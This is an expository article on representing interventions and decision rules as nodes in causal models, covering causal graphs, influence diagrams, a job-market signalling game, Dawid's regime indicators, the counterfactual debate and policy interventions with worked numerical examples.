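# Mechanism variables and regime indicators: representing decision rules as nodes in causal models

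## Causal graphs, games and the difference between a decision and a decision rule

A causal model describes a system mathematically as a set of variables and, for each variable, an account of how its value depends on the others. Researchers usually draw the model as a graph, with a node for every variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. When the system contains people or machines that make choices, the standard graph has nodes for their actions but none for the rules by which they choose. Since the 1990s, statisticians and computer scientists have proposed several ways of adding the missing nodes. A regime indicator is a node that records whether, and how, someone is intervening on a variable. A mechanism variable is a node whose value is the function or probability distribution that determines another variable. If that variable is an action, this value is the agent's decision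 rule. These devices build on two older tools, the causal graph and the influence diagram.

### Causal graphs and interventions

Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use a job-training programme as a running example. L stands for a person's characteristics, such as motivation, A for whether the person enrols, and Y for whether the person later has a job. Motivation affects both enrolment and employment, and enrolment may affect employment, so the arrows are L → A, L → Y and A → Y. The variables with arrows into Y, here L and A, are called its parents. The graph is acyclic, which means that following the arrows forward from a variable never leads back to it.

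A Bayesian network is a graph of this kind together with one conditional distribution per variable. Multiplying these distributions gives the probability of any combination of values:

P(L, A, Y) = P(L) × P(A | L) × P(Y | L, A)

In general the joint distribution is the product, over all variables V, of P(V | parents of V). This factorisation is purely statistical. For example, the graphs A → B → C and A ← B → C both imply only that A and C are independent given B, so correlations alone cannot distinguish them. A *causal* Bayesian network also assumes that when somebody sets a variable from outside, the factor for that variable changes and every other factor stays the same. Setting A to the value a, written do(A = a), therefore deletes the factor P(A | L) and leaves P(L) × P(Y | A = a, L).

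An invented example shows what the deletion does. Suppose half of the population is motivated, and 80% of motivated people and 20% of unmotivated people enrol. Motivated people have an 80% chance of finding work if they enrol and a 70% chance if they do not, and for unmotivated people the chances are 40% and 30%. Then 72% of those who enrol find work, compared with 38% of those who do not. Most of this 34-point gap is due to motivation. If an official assigned everybody to the programme, 60% would find work, compared with 50% if the official barred everybody from it, so enrolment raises the share who find work by 10 points.

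The assumption that the other factors stay the same is called modularity or autonomy, and it can fail. Wang and colleagues note that treating a patient may change the patient's behaviour, or how people report the outcome, in ways the model leaves out. Such failures are a nuisance in medicine, but they are close to the normal case with agents who reason about one another, because these agents change their behaviour when they learn that something else has changed.

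A structural causal model goes one level deeper and replaces each conditional distribution with an equation. Every variable is a deterministic function of its parents and of a background term that the model does not explain, and all the randomness sits in the background terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates the equations with a gas grill and no randomness at all:

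- gas level = gas connected × knob setting
- flame = gas level × igniter
- how well the meat cooks = flame × meat on the grill

Suppose the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on. The flame is then 3, and the meat comes out well done. If somebody forces the flame to 1, "flame = 1" replaces the equation for the flame, and the meat comes out rare. The gas level stays at 3, because changing an effect does not change its causes. Structural models can also answer counterfactual questions about a particular case, such as how this piece of meat would have turned out on a lower flame, which causal Bayesian networks generally cannot.

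A hard intervention fixes a variable to a value, while a soft intervention replaces the variable's conditional distribution with another one. In the training example, a recruitment drive that raises enrolment among unmotivated people from 20% to 60%, and leaves enrolment among motivated people unchanged, is soft because enrolment still depends on motivation. Overall employment rises from 55% to 57%. Papers define the two terms differently. *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (2019) calls an intervention hard whenever it cuts a variable off from its causes, even if it then draws the value at random, and soft only if the original causes keep their influence, so neither kind includes the other. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), Hammond, Fox and colleagues let a soft intervention install any new distribution, with new parents if needed, and treat a hard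 intervention as the special case that puts all the probability on one value. A recent survey, *Causal Bayesian Optimization* (2026), notes that the broader literature also counts installing a policy as a soft intervention. The broad sense suits the study of decision rules better, because a decision rule is a conditional distribution that can be replaced with another.

### Reading independence off a graph

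A causal graph also shows which variables can carry information about which others. The criterion is d-separation, which is applied to one path at a time. A path is any unbroken sequence of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. The arrows at each intermediate variable on a path form one of three patterns.

In a chain such as knob → gas level → flame, knowing the middle variable blocks the path. Someone who already knows the gas level learns nothing more about the flame from the knob's position.

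A fork, such as enrolment ← motivation → employment, behaves the same way. If the training had no effect on employment, this would be the only path between enrolment and employment. The two would still be associated across the population, but not among people with the same motivation.

A collider, where two arrows meet, does the opposite. In knob → gas level ← gas connected, an observer learns nothing about the connection from the knob's position alone. An observer who also knows that the gas level is zero can infer from a knob at 3 that the gas is disconnected. Knowing the value of the collider, or of anything downstream of it such as the flame, opens the path.

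A set of known variables d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them. X and Y are then independent given that set in every distribution that fits the graph. If some path remains open, X and Y are dependent given that set in at least one such distribution.

### Influence diagrams, with one agent or several

An influence diagram is a Bayesian network that includes an agent's decisions. Chance nodes, drawn as circles, are ordinary random variables. Decision nodes, drawn as squares, are the agent's choices. Utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, are real-valued and have no children, and the agent tries to maximize their expected sum. Arrows into chance and utility nodes mean influence, as before. Arrows into a decision node are called information edges and mean that the agent knows the parent's value when it decides. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*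 (2019) draws information edges as dotted lines to distinguish the two meanings. A decision node has no conditional distribution until the agent chooses one.

*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) extended the format to several agents, each with its own decision and utility nodes. In the paper's first example, Alice may build a patio and is considering poisoning her neighbour Bob's tree because it would block the patio's view of the ocean. Bob cannot see whether she has poisoned the tree, but he can see whether it is getting sick, and he may pay for a tree doctor. The diagram has an arrow to Bob's decision from the tree's sickness but none from the poisoning, and only this missing arrow represents what Bob does not know. These diagrams can also be more compact than game trees. If n landowners build along a new road and each sees only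 what stands immediately to the north, the diagram grows in proportion to n while the game tree grows exponentially.

The central definition is that of a decision rule. For each combination of values that the agent might observe at a decision, the rule gives a probability distribution over the options. Koller and Milch point out that this is exactly the form of a conditional distribution at a chance node. Once every decision has a rule, the diagram is therefore an ordinary Bayesian network, and its joint distribution is the product of the given factors and the chosen ones:

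P(all variables) = ∏ P(V | parents of V) × ∏ π_D(D | parents of D)

The first product is over chance and utility nodes, and the second is over decision nodes, where π_D is the rule at decision D. An agent's policy is the set of all its rules, and a policy profile is the set of all the agents' policies. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the structural version, in which a rule is a deterministic function of what the agent observes and a private source of randomness.

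A policy profile determines every agent's expected utility. A policy is a best response if no other policy would give the agent more expected utility while the other agents keep theirs. A profile is a Nash equilibrium if every policy in it is a best response. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adopts these definitions for systems of learning agents.

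Influence diagrams in general have no causal meaning, as *Agent Incentives* (2021) notes, so the paper assumes that the edges reflect the causal structure of the environment. Hammond and colleagues make the same assumption for multiple agents. They define a causal game as a multi-agent influence diagram that becomes a *causal* Bayesian network whatever decision rules the agents adopt.

### The job-market game

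The standard illustration in Hammond and colleagues is a small signalling game, where one player's costly action may reveal something the other player cannot see. A worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability. The worker knows which, and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system, which observes only the worker's education, then either offers the worker a job or does not.

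A job is worth 5 to the worker. University costs a hard-working person 1 and a lazy one 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. The eight possible outcomes have these payoffs:

| Temperament | University | Job offer | Worker | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hard-working | yes | yes | 4 | 3 |
| hard-working | yes | no | −1 | −1 |
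| hard-working | no | yes | 5 | 3 |
| hard-working | no | no | 0 | −1 |
| lazy | yes | yes | 3 | −2 |
| lazy | yes | no | −2 | 0 |
| lazy | no | yes | 5 | −2 |
| lazy | no | no | 0 | 0 |

The graph has five nodes: temperament T, the worker's decision D1, the firm's decision D2, and the utilities U1 and U2. Information edges run from T to D1 and from D1 to D2. The worker's utility has T, D1 and D2 as parents, and the firm's has T and D2. There is no arrow from T to D2 because the hiring system cannot observe temperament.

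For any fixed pair of rules, D1 d-separates T from D2, because every path between them has either D1 as the middle of a chain or fork, or a utility node as a collider. An outsider who knows that someone has a degree therefore learns nothing more about that person's temperament from hearing that they were offered a job.

### One action, many rules

Suppose a worker is hard-working and goes to university. The decision is that the variable D1 takes the value "go". The decision rule behind it could be "go if and only if hard-working" or "always go", since both produce the same action in this case. A rule for the worker consists of two numbers, the probability of going if hard-working and the probability of going if lazy. What one hard-working person does gives evidence only about the first, because the second concerns what the worker would have done if lazy.

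The hiring system's best decision depends on the worker's decision rule, although the system observes only the worker's action. Let r be the probability that a graduate is hard-working. Hiring the graduate brings the firm 3r − 2(1 − r) = 5r − 2 on average, and rejecting brings −r, so hiring is better whenever r exceeds one third. If workers go to university only when they are hard-working, r is 1 and the firm should hire. If everybody goes, r is one half and hiring is still better, by 0.5 to −0.5. If workers go if and only if they are lazy, r is 0 and the firm should reject every graduate. The system observes the same degree in all three cases. Koller and Milch make the same point with a card game in which one player sees a card and bets, and the other sees only the bet. What the bet reveals about the card depends on the first player's betting rule.

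Best responses are also properties of rules. Suppose the worker goes to university if and only if hard-working, and the firm hires only graduates. The firm is doing as well as it can given the worker's rule, but the worker could do better, because a lazy worker gets 0 by staying away and 5 − 2 = 3 by going. The worker's best response to this hiring rule is always to go, which raises the worker's expected utility from 2 to 3.5. "Always go" and "hire graduates only" form one of the game's several Nash equilibria.

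### What does the rule depend on?

Now change the game a little, one item at a time.

If only a quarter of workers are hard-working and everybody goes to university, r falls to one quarter, which is below the threshold, so a firm that had been hiring graduates should now reject them.

If going to university lowers a lazy worker's payoff by 6 instead of 2, a lazy worker who gets a degree and then a job ends up with −1, compared with 0 for not going. The worker's best response to "hire graduates only" is then to go to university if and only if they are hard-working.

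If the firm hires everybody, a degree is pure cost and the worker should never go.

In each case, a change in the population, in somebody's payoffs or in the other player's rule makes a different rule optimal. The graph stays the same throughout, with T as the only parent of D1 and D1 as the only parent of D2.

The modeller could partly fix this by adding the share of hard-working people as a chance node, with an information edge into the firm's decision. The firm's rule would then take two inputs, the degree and the share, and the graph would show the dependence on the share. But the firm also adopts this larger rule for reasons, so the same question applies to it. The worker's rule is harder to add because it is neither a chance event nor an action. Each player's rule is also a response to the other's, and an acyclic graph cannot show this mutual dependence.

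Hammond and colleagues observe that game theorists traditionally present a game as an object to solve and leave the procedure that yields the solution out of the representation. The information edges into a decision show what the agent knows when it acts. To also show what the agent's decision rule depends on, the graph needs a node for the rule.

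## Representing an intervention as a node: from switch variables in the 1990s to Dawid's regime indicators

Researchers added nodes for interventions to causal graphs before they added nodes for decision rules. The do-operation deletes arrows, which produces a second graph. In 1993 the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed keeping one graph and adding a switch as an extra parent of each variable. While the switch is idle, the variable depends on its other parents as usual. Any other position forces the variable to a particular value. In the job-training example, the switch for enrolment would have three positions, which let people choose, enrol everybody or bar everybody.

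Richardson and Robins (2023) note in *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* that Spirtes and colleagues used similar nodes in the same year, calling them "policy variables". The statistician Philip Dawid later built an approach to causal inference on the idea. In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020), he calls Pearl the pioneer and says he does not understand why Pearl largely gave up the device so soon.

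### Causes as a decision maker sees them

Pearl's switch shows what an intervention does in a graph whose arrows already have a causal meaning. Heckerman and Shachter instead defined cause in terms of decisions, in *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (2013), which first appeared in 1994.

They begin with a set of decisions and define the "fixed set" as the uncertain variables that would come out the same whatever the decision maker chose. For the decision whether to smoke, the fixed set includes a person's genes but not lung cancer. A set of variables C causes x, with respect to the decisions, if x is outside the fixed set, x would come out the same under all choices that lead to the same values of C, and no smaller set than C meets this second condition.

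Under this definition, what counts as a cause depends on which decisions are available. If the only decision is whether to smoke, smoking alone counts as a cause of lung cancer. If people could also change their genes by retroviral therapy, the causes would be smoking and genotype together. The definition is also subjective. Someone who believes that a gene produces both the desire to smoke and the cancer will draw a different diagram from someone who doesn't, and Heckerman and Shachter count both as correct as long as each acts consistently with their own beliefs.

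In one of Heckerman and Shachter's examples, which anticipates a later dispute, somebody bets on heads or tails with a fair coin. The chance of winning is one half either way, so an ordinary influence diagram that leaves out the coin needs no arrow from the bet to winning. But on any particular toss, changing the bet would change whether the person wins, so winning is outside the fixed set and Heckerman and Shachter add the arrow. They compare the outcomes of two bets on the same toss, only one of which is made. Dawid compares probability distributions instead, and by his definition the bet has no effect on winning in a model without the coin.

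### Dawid's regime indicator

Dawid set out his version of the switch in *Influence Diagrams for Causal Modelling and Inference* (2002) and restated it for a wider audience in a survey, *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014). For a variable X, the regime indicator F_X takes either the value "idle" or one of the values of X. It has no parents and no probability distribution. The graph shows it as a square decision node whose only arrow runs to X. Dawid calls a graph with such nodes an augmented graph.

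Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti (2012), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments*, write out the conditional distribution of X for each kind of regime. In Dawid's notation:

- P(x | parents, F_X = idle) = P(x | parents), the distribution that generates the ordinary data
- P(x | parents, F_X = x′) = 1 if x = x′, and 0 otherwise

The parents of X do not appear on the right-hand side of the second line, which has the same effect as deleting the arrows into X. Didelez and colleagues also let an indicator's value be a whole strategy, such as a plan that sets a patient's dose by age and sex. A single indicator can cover several variables. *Stochastic Mechanistic Interaction* (Berzuini and Dawid, 2018) uses one with a value for each joint setting of two causes, plus an idle value.

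X is the value that a variable took, and F_X is how it came to take that value. If X = 1 means that a patient received a treatment, then F_X = idle with X = 1 means that the patient's doctor prescribed it, and F_X = 1 means that an experimenter imposed it. F_X has no distribution because it specifies which joint distribution applies to the other variables, and Dawid compares it to a statistical parameter.

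The distributions in different regimes need not resemble one another. Didelez and colleagues point out that in general a modeller ought to draw a separate graph for each regime. Drawing a single augmented graph assumes modularity, which the graph represents by having no arrow from F_X to any variable except X.

### Independence from a variable that is not random

To draw conclusions from an augmented graph, Dawid needed statements such as "recovery is independent of the regime", although the regime is not random. Ordinarily, "Y is independent of Z given W" means that once W is known, the distribution of Y is the same for every value of Z. This definition requires a distribution for Y at each combination of values of Z and W, but not a distribution for Z or W themselves, so either can be a regime indicator. Dawid calls this more general form of independence extended conditional independence.

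The usual rules for combining independence statements still apply, except that an indicator may not be the first term in a premise or a conclusion, because "F_X is independent of Y" would require a distribution for F_X. D-separation also still applies, so a reader can find the independences in an augmented graph by checking paths as before.

Two such statements have direct causal meanings. "Y is independent of F_X" implies that the distribution of Y is the same under every intervention on X, so X has no effect on Y. "Y is independent of F_X given X" means that anyone who knows the value of X can ignore how it arose. In symbols, for every value x,

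P(y | X = x, F_X = idle) = P(y | X = x, F_X = x) = P(y | F_X = x)

The first equality is the independence statement. The second holds because X is certain to equal x when an intervention sets it to x. The left side is a quantity that researchers can estimate from observational data, and the right side is the result of an intervention. When the two are equal, there is no confounding, and the observed association between X and Y is the causal effect. The corresponding graph is F_X → X → Y, with no arrow from F_X to Y.

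Confounding is defined here as a difference between two regimes, without reference to a confounder. Dawid thinks researchers can seldom justify assuming that there is no confounding, except after randomisation.

### An example with severe and mild patients

An invented example shows how far the two regimes can differ. Half of all patients are severe cases. Doctors treat 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. Among 1,000 patients, this gives:

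| Severity | Treatment | Patients | Recovered | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| severe | treated | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| severe | untreated | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| mild | treated | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| mild | untreated | 400 | 280 | 70% |

Of the 500 treated patients, 260 (52%) recovered, compared with 300 (60%) of the 500 untreated patients. The treatment looks harmful, but 80% of the treated patients were severe cases, while only 20% of the untreated were.

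Let U be severity, X treatment and Y recovery. The arrows are U → X, U → Y and X → Y, plus F_X → X. Two paths lead from F_X to Y. Knowing X blocks the first, F_X → X → Y. It opens the second, F_X → X ← U → Y, because X is a collider there. Somebody who knows only that a patient received the treatment can therefore learn something about recovery from hearing who chose it. If a doctor did, the patient is probably severe, and if an experimenter treated everybody, the chance is only one half. Knowing U as well blocks the second path. The graph thus implies two independences:

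1. U is independent of F_X. Intervening on treatment does not change how many patients are severe.
2. Y is independent of F_X given X and U. Among patients of the same severity with the same treatment, it makes no difference who chose the treatment.

Dawid calls a variable that satisfies both conditions a sufficient covariate. Together they yield a formula for the effect of an intervention in three steps. By the rules of probability,

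P(y | F_X = x) = Σ_u P(y | u, F_X = x) × P(u | F_X = x)

Since X is certain to equal x in this regime, adding X = x to the first factor changes nothing:

P(y | F_X = x) = Σ_u P(y | u, X = x, F_X = x) × P(u | F_X = x)

Condition 2 now lets us replace F_X = x with F_X = idle in the first factor, and condition 1 lets us do the same in the second:

P(y | F_X = x) = Σ_u P(y | u, X = x, F_X = idle) × P(u | F_X = idle)

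This equation is the adjustment formula, or back-door formula, and every term on its right-hand side comes from ordinary data. Treating all patients gives a recovery rate of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.55. Treating none gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45.

| Regime | Severe cases among the treated | Recovery if treated | Recovery if untreated | Recovery overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F_X = idle | 80% | 52% | 60% | 56% |
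| F_X = 1 (treat everybody) | 50% | 55% | – | 55% |
| F_X = 0 (treat nobody) | – | – | 45% | 45% |

The treatment raises recovery by 10 points on average, although treated patients in the ordinary data do 8 points worse than untreated ones. The doctors' practice yields slightly more recoveries than treating everybody, because the treatment lowers recovery among mild patients and the doctors mostly withhold it from them.

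The formula requires both treated and untreated patients at each level of severity. If doctors treated every severe patient, the data would contain no recovery rate for untreated severe patients. The formula also depends on the two independences, which observational data cannot test because both compare the ordinary regime with one that nobody has observed. If doctors had also responded to frailty and nobody had recorded it, the formula would still produce an answer, but it could be wrong.

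*Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) uses causal diagrams to determine whether a set of assumptions is sufficient to identify a causal effect from non-experimental data and, if it is, to derive the formula. The general method for such derivations is the do-calculus, which has three rules. Dawid showed that all three follow immediately from extended conditional independence. The derivation above used special cases of two of them. One rule lets the modeller replace an action with an observation, as when the derivation replaced the recovery rate of severe patients whom an experimenter treats with that of severe patients whom doctors treated. Another lets the modeller drop an action that makes no difference, as when the derivation replaced the share of severe patients under intervention with the ordinary share. The third lets the modeller drop an observation, and Dawid notes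 that it is redundant in his version.

### What the arrows mean

Correlations alone cannot distinguish A → B → C from A ← B → C, but adding an indicator F_A for interventions on A makes the two graphs distinguishable. In F_A → A → B → C, intervening on A may change B and C. In F_A → A ← B → C, B and C are independent of F_A, so intervening on A changes neither.

However, one indicator does not settle the direction of every arrow. Dawid (2024), in *What Is a Causal Graph?*, points out that reversing the arrow between B and C in the second graph leaves all the independences unchanged. On his reading, this arrow therefore does not show whether B affects C, though it would if the graph also had an indicator for B or C. For Dawid, a graph has no causal content beyond its independences. He regards the arrows as something like an architect's construction lines, which help in drawing the plan but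 correspond to nothing in the house.

Hernán and Robins give the arrows more meaning than Dawid does. Suppose researchers study a treatment using an instrument, a variable that is associated with the treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. They could draw an arrow from the instrument to the treatment, or an unobserved common cause of the two. Hernán and Robins regard these graphs as essentially different, but Dawid regards them as the same model because both imply the same independences among the variables of interest and the indicator for the treatment.

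Pearl gives every arrow in a causal graph a causal meaning. Dawid interprets such a graph as shorthand for one in which every variable has its own regime indicator. In that fuller graph, reversing any arrow changes the independences. He prefers to draw the indicators, because a reader who sees only the plain graph cannot tell whether its author is making causal claims or only statistical ones. He also warns against adding them automatically, because each one brings strong assumptions about what stays the same across regimes, and the modeller has to defend those assumptions in each case.

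### The dispute over counterfactuals

Dawid's approach also avoids counterfactuals, which he regards as one of its main advantages. The rival potential-outcomes approach assigns each patient two outcomes, Y₁ if treated and Y₀ if untreated, and assumes both are real although nobody can observe more than one. A structural causal model implies the same pair, because a patient's background term does not change with the treatment.

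The objection is that this pair contains information that no data could supply. Among the severe patients in the example, half recover if treated and a fifth recover if untreated. At least two populations fit these figures:

| Type of severe patient | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| recovers either way | 20% | 0% |
| recovers only if treated | 30% | 50% |
| recovers only if untreated | 0% | 20% |
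| does not recover either way | 50% | 30% |

The treatment harms nobody in population A, but in population B it prevents one in five severe patients from recovering. An experiment of any size that recorded only treatment, severity and recovery would give the same results in both. Dawid therefore separates causal claims into "sheep", which depend only on the distribution of each potential outcome taken separately, such as the average effect on severe patients (a gain of 30 points), and "goats", which depend on the joint distribution of the potential outcomes, such as the share of severe patients whom the treatment harms.

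Goats can also appear in ordinary statistics. Jerzy Neyman, who introduced potential outcomes in his work on agricultural experiments, analysed a standard test for differences between treatments. Under his analysis, the test was valid for some designs only if switching treatments would change the yield of every plot by the same amount. No experiment could show whether this condition holds, and Dawid finds it troubling that the validity of a test should depend on it.

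Dawid made his case in *Causal Inference Without Counterfactuals* (2000), which the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* printed with replies from Pearl, Rubin, Robins and Greenland, and others. In his reply, *Comment* (2000), Pearl placed the paper in a long line of well-meant statistical crusades against metaphysics and gave Ohm's law as a counterexample. The law implies that the ratio of voltage to current across a resistor is the same for all currents, including those nobody has yet observed. People usually express this hypothetically, by saying what the voltage would have been if the current had been different.

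The example shows that some counterfactual claims have empirical content. An engineer can check such a claim by passing a different current through the same resistor, but nobody can return a patient to the state before treatment and withhold it. Pearl's argument is therefore strong where a law or a repeatable test connects the two cases. It does not help to decide between populations A and B.

Dawid does not reject counterfactuals everywhere. He distinguishes the effects of causes, such as what will happen if we treat this patient, from the causes of effects, such as whether the treatment was the reason this patient recovered. Courts ask the second kind of question, and he accepts that it seems to need some form of counterfactual reasoning. In population A, 60% of the severe patients who recovered under treatment would not have recovered without it. In population B, none of them would have.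 The data fit both populations, so they show only that the probability that treatment was the reason for such a patient's recovery lies between 60% and 100%. A fully specified structural model would give a single figure, but Dawid argues that another model that fits every possible observation equally well would give a different one.

Dawid holds that regimes are enough for studying the effects of causes. He objects to calling P(y | F_X = 1) a "counterfactual distribution", as is common, because the distribution is a prediction about a new patient whom somebody might treat and contradicts no known fact.

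Some quantities that look counterfactual can also be calculated from regimes alone. An example is the effect of treatment on the patients whom doctors actually treated, which seems to depend on how those same patients would have done untreated. Under the doctors' practice, 560 of the 1,000 patients recover, and 450 would recover if nobody were treated. The difference of 110 must come from the 500 treated patients, so treatment raised their recovery rate by 22 percentage points. The calculation does not use severity, but it does assume that some sufficient covariate exists.

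Didelez and colleagues treat direct effects similarly. A drug may work through its chemistry and also through the patient's belief in being treated. To isolate the chemistry, Pearl had used counterfactuals to define a "natural direct effect", in which the drug changes but the patient's belief remains what it would have been without the drug. Didelez and colleagues instead draw the belief from the distribution it has without the drug. A placebo study does something close to this, since everyone receives tablets that look identical.

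Richardson and Robins, who work with potential outcomes themselves, share part of Dawid's complaint. Users of structural causal models typically assume that the background terms of different variables are independent. Richardson and Robins object that this assumption is untestable and that it lets researchers identify quantities that no randomised experiment on the observed variables could.

Their own single-world intervention graphs avoid this assumption by considering one intervention at a time. Each graph splits the treatment node into two halves. The first half is the treatment the patient would have received without the intervention, and it keeps the incoming arrows. The second half is the value the intervention imposes, and it keeps the outgoing arrows. No such graph contains both Y₁ and Y₀, so no assumption is needed about how the two are related.

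By 2020 Dawid had added a variable for the treatment a patient was going to receive, separate from the treatment then applied. Richardson and Robins call this a marked advance on his earlier theory because it makes a further claim about what exists, and they reformulate his theory to match their graphs exactly. The main remaining difference is that the standard potential-outcome view treats a patient's outcomes under different interventions as variables that exist together, while Dawid assumes only a separate distribution for each regime. In 2024 he still described the augmented graph as the cleanest way to represent a causal problem.

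### Parameter nodes

F_X overrides the doctors' prescribing rule but does not represent it. The rule in the example is a pair of treatment probabilities, 0.8 for severe patients and 0.2 for mild ones, and no node in the augmented graph has this pair as its value. Dawid's 2002 paper also contains parameter nodes, which can represent such a rule. A parameter node is an extra parent of a variable, and its value is the conditional distribution of that variable given its ordinary parents.

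In the example, Θ_X is the pair (0.8, 0.2), Θ_Y consists of the four recovery rates, and Θ_U is the share of severe cases. Θ_X determines how treatment depends on severity when F_X is idle, but does not affect treatment when F_X is 1 or 0. If the parameter nodes have no links to one another, a statistician with complete records can estimate each separately, since learning how doctors prescribe gives no information about how well the drug works.

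Dawid remarked that parameter nodes might be linked, but he did not pursue the idea. A link from Θ_Y to Θ_X would matter if the doctors prescribe with recovery in mind. Suppose a better version of the drug raises recovery among treated mild patients from 60% to 90% and changes nothing else. Overall recovery rises from 56% to 59% if the prescribing rule stays at (0.8, 0.2), and to 67% if the doctors respond by treating every mild patient.

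## Imposing a policy instead of a value: from Pearl's conditional actions to the calculus of 2020

In the patient example, the drug helps severe patients and harms mild ones. A doctor can see which patients are severe, so the obvious plan is to treat only those. This plan is a rule that sets the treatment variable X according to severity, whereas treating everybody or treating nobody ignores severity and fixes X at one value. The regime indicator must therefore take the whole rule as its value.

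Didelez and colleagues write the indicator as σ_X instead of F_X, and much of the later literature follows them. They distinguish four kinds of regime:

| Regime | What determines X | Patient example |
|---|---|---|
| idle | whatever determined it before | doctors treat 80% of severe and 20% of mild patients |
| atomic | a constant | treat everybody |
| conditional | a function of observed variables | treat only the severe |
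| random | a probability distribution, which may depend on observed variables | treat the severe, and draw lots among the mild |

A random regime has the same form as a decision rule. Atomic and conditional regimes are the special cases that put all the probability on one option.

### The effect of a single policy

Pearl dealt with conditional actions in chapter 4 of his book *Causality* (2000). Let Z be the information the policy uses and g the function that turns it into a treatment. If X does not affect Z, then

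P(y | do(X = g(Z))) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P(z), with x = g(z) in each term

To see why, we can split the population by the value of Z. Treatment does not affect Z, so the policy leaves each group's weight P(z) unchanged. Everyone in the group Z = z receives the same treatment g(z), so the policy is a fixed action for that group. The condition on Z also rules out policies that make no sense, such as choosing a treatment based on a blood test that the treatment will alter.

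A stochastic policy π(x | z) replaces the single treatment in each group with a lottery. The lottery uses nothing about the patient except z, so the result for the group is the average of the results of the fixed actions, weighted by their probabilities:

P(y; σ_X = π) = Σ_z Σ_x P(y | do(x), z) × π(x | z) × P(z)

The modeller chooses π and can estimate P(z) from the data, so the only causal difficulty is identifying P(y | do(x), z), the effect of a fixed action among people with Z = z. This effect is identifiable if the causal graph and the distribution of the observed variables determine it uniquely. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012; first appeared in 2006) gives an algorithm for these conditional effects that is complete, meaning it finds a formula whenever one exists.

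Severity is a sufficient covariate in the patient example, so P(y | do(x), z) is simply the recovery rate in the table for patients of that severity and treatment. If a policy treats a share *a* of severe patients and a share *b* of mild ones, then

recovery = 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.3a) + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.1b) = 0.45 + 0.15a − 0.05b

| Policy | Severe treated (a) | Mild treated (b) | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
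| treat only the mild | 0 | 1 | 40% |
| treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 45% |
| toss a coin for each patient | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| treat everybody | 1 | 1 | 55% |
| existing practice | 0.8 | 0.2 | 56% |
| treat only the severe | 1 | 0 | 60% |

Treating only the severe patients leads to more recoveries than either fixed action or the doctors' own decisions. Since recovery is linear in *a* and *b*, no randomised rule can do better than the best deterministic one. Dawid and Didelez (2010), in *Identifying the consequences of dynamic treatment strategies*, point out that, more generally, a single decision maker can always find an optimal strategy that does not randomise.

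### Sequences of decisions

Many treatments involve a series of choices. Doctors adjust the dose of an anticoagulant after each blood test, and they may start antiretroviral therapy once a patient's CD4 cell count drops below some level. Dawid and Didelez call a plan static if it fixes all the actions in advance, and dynamic if each action may depend on what has happened so far.

In a dynamic strategy, an observation can be both a result of one treatment and a reason for the next. An invented example shows the trouble this causes. A clinic decides whether to give drug A, checks after a week whether the patient has improved, and then decides whether to add drug B. On drug A, 60% of patients improve within the week, compared with 30% of patients without it. Drug A has no other influence on recovery, which depends on early improvement and drug B as follows:

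| Improved after a week | Recovery with drug B | Recovery without drug B |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 70% | 80% |
| no | 50% | 20% |

Suppose doctors treating patients on drug A add drug B for 80% of those who have not improved early and 10% of those who have. Then 53% of the patients on both drugs recover, compared with 72% of those on drug A alone. Drug B looks harmful because it mostly goes to patients who are doing badly, although giving it to everyone on drug A would raise recovery from 56% to 62%. The standard remedy is to compare patients with the same early improvement. But the same adjustment makes drug A appear useless, because drug A affects recovery only through early improvement.

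The solution is to calculate backwards from the end. Under the strategy "give everybody drug A, then give drug B to those who have not improved", 80% of the improved patients recover without drug B, and 50% of the others recover with it. With drug A, 60% of patients improve and 40% do not, so the overall recovery rate is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68. The same rule for drug B without drug A gives 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59, so drug A raises the recovery rate by 9 percentage points under this rule.

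Dawid and Didelez write the general case as a sequence L₁, A₁, L₂, A₂, …, L_N, A_N, Y, in which each L is a set of observations, each A is an action and Y is the outcome. One indicator σ covers all the actions. Let f(history) be the expected outcome given everything up to some point. For a complete history, f is the average outcome of such patients in the ordinary data. Two steps then alternate, moving back through time:

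- before an action, f(history) = Σ_a π(a | history) × f(history, a)
- before an observation, f(history) = Σ_l P(l | history) × f(history, l)

The strategy supplies π and the ordinary data supply P(l | history). When no history is left, f is the expected outcome of the strategy. Writing all the steps out at once gives the g-formula, which the epidemiologist James Robins introduced in 1986:

P(y; σ = π) = Σ P(y | all l, all a) × ∏ P(lᵢ | earlier l and a) × ∏ πᵢ(aᵢ | earlier l and a, lᵢ)

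The sum runs over all values of the observations and actions. Only the factors for the actions differ from those in the joint distribution of the ordinary data.

### When the other factors stay the same

Keeping the other factors unchanged is an assumption that Dawid and Didelez call stability. It requires each Lᵢ to be independent of σ given the earlier observations and actions, and Y to be independent of σ given all the observations and actions. In the graph, σ then has an arrow to every action and to no other node. In the two-drug example, a patient on drug A must be just as likely to improve when a protocol prescribes the drug as when a doctor chooses it.

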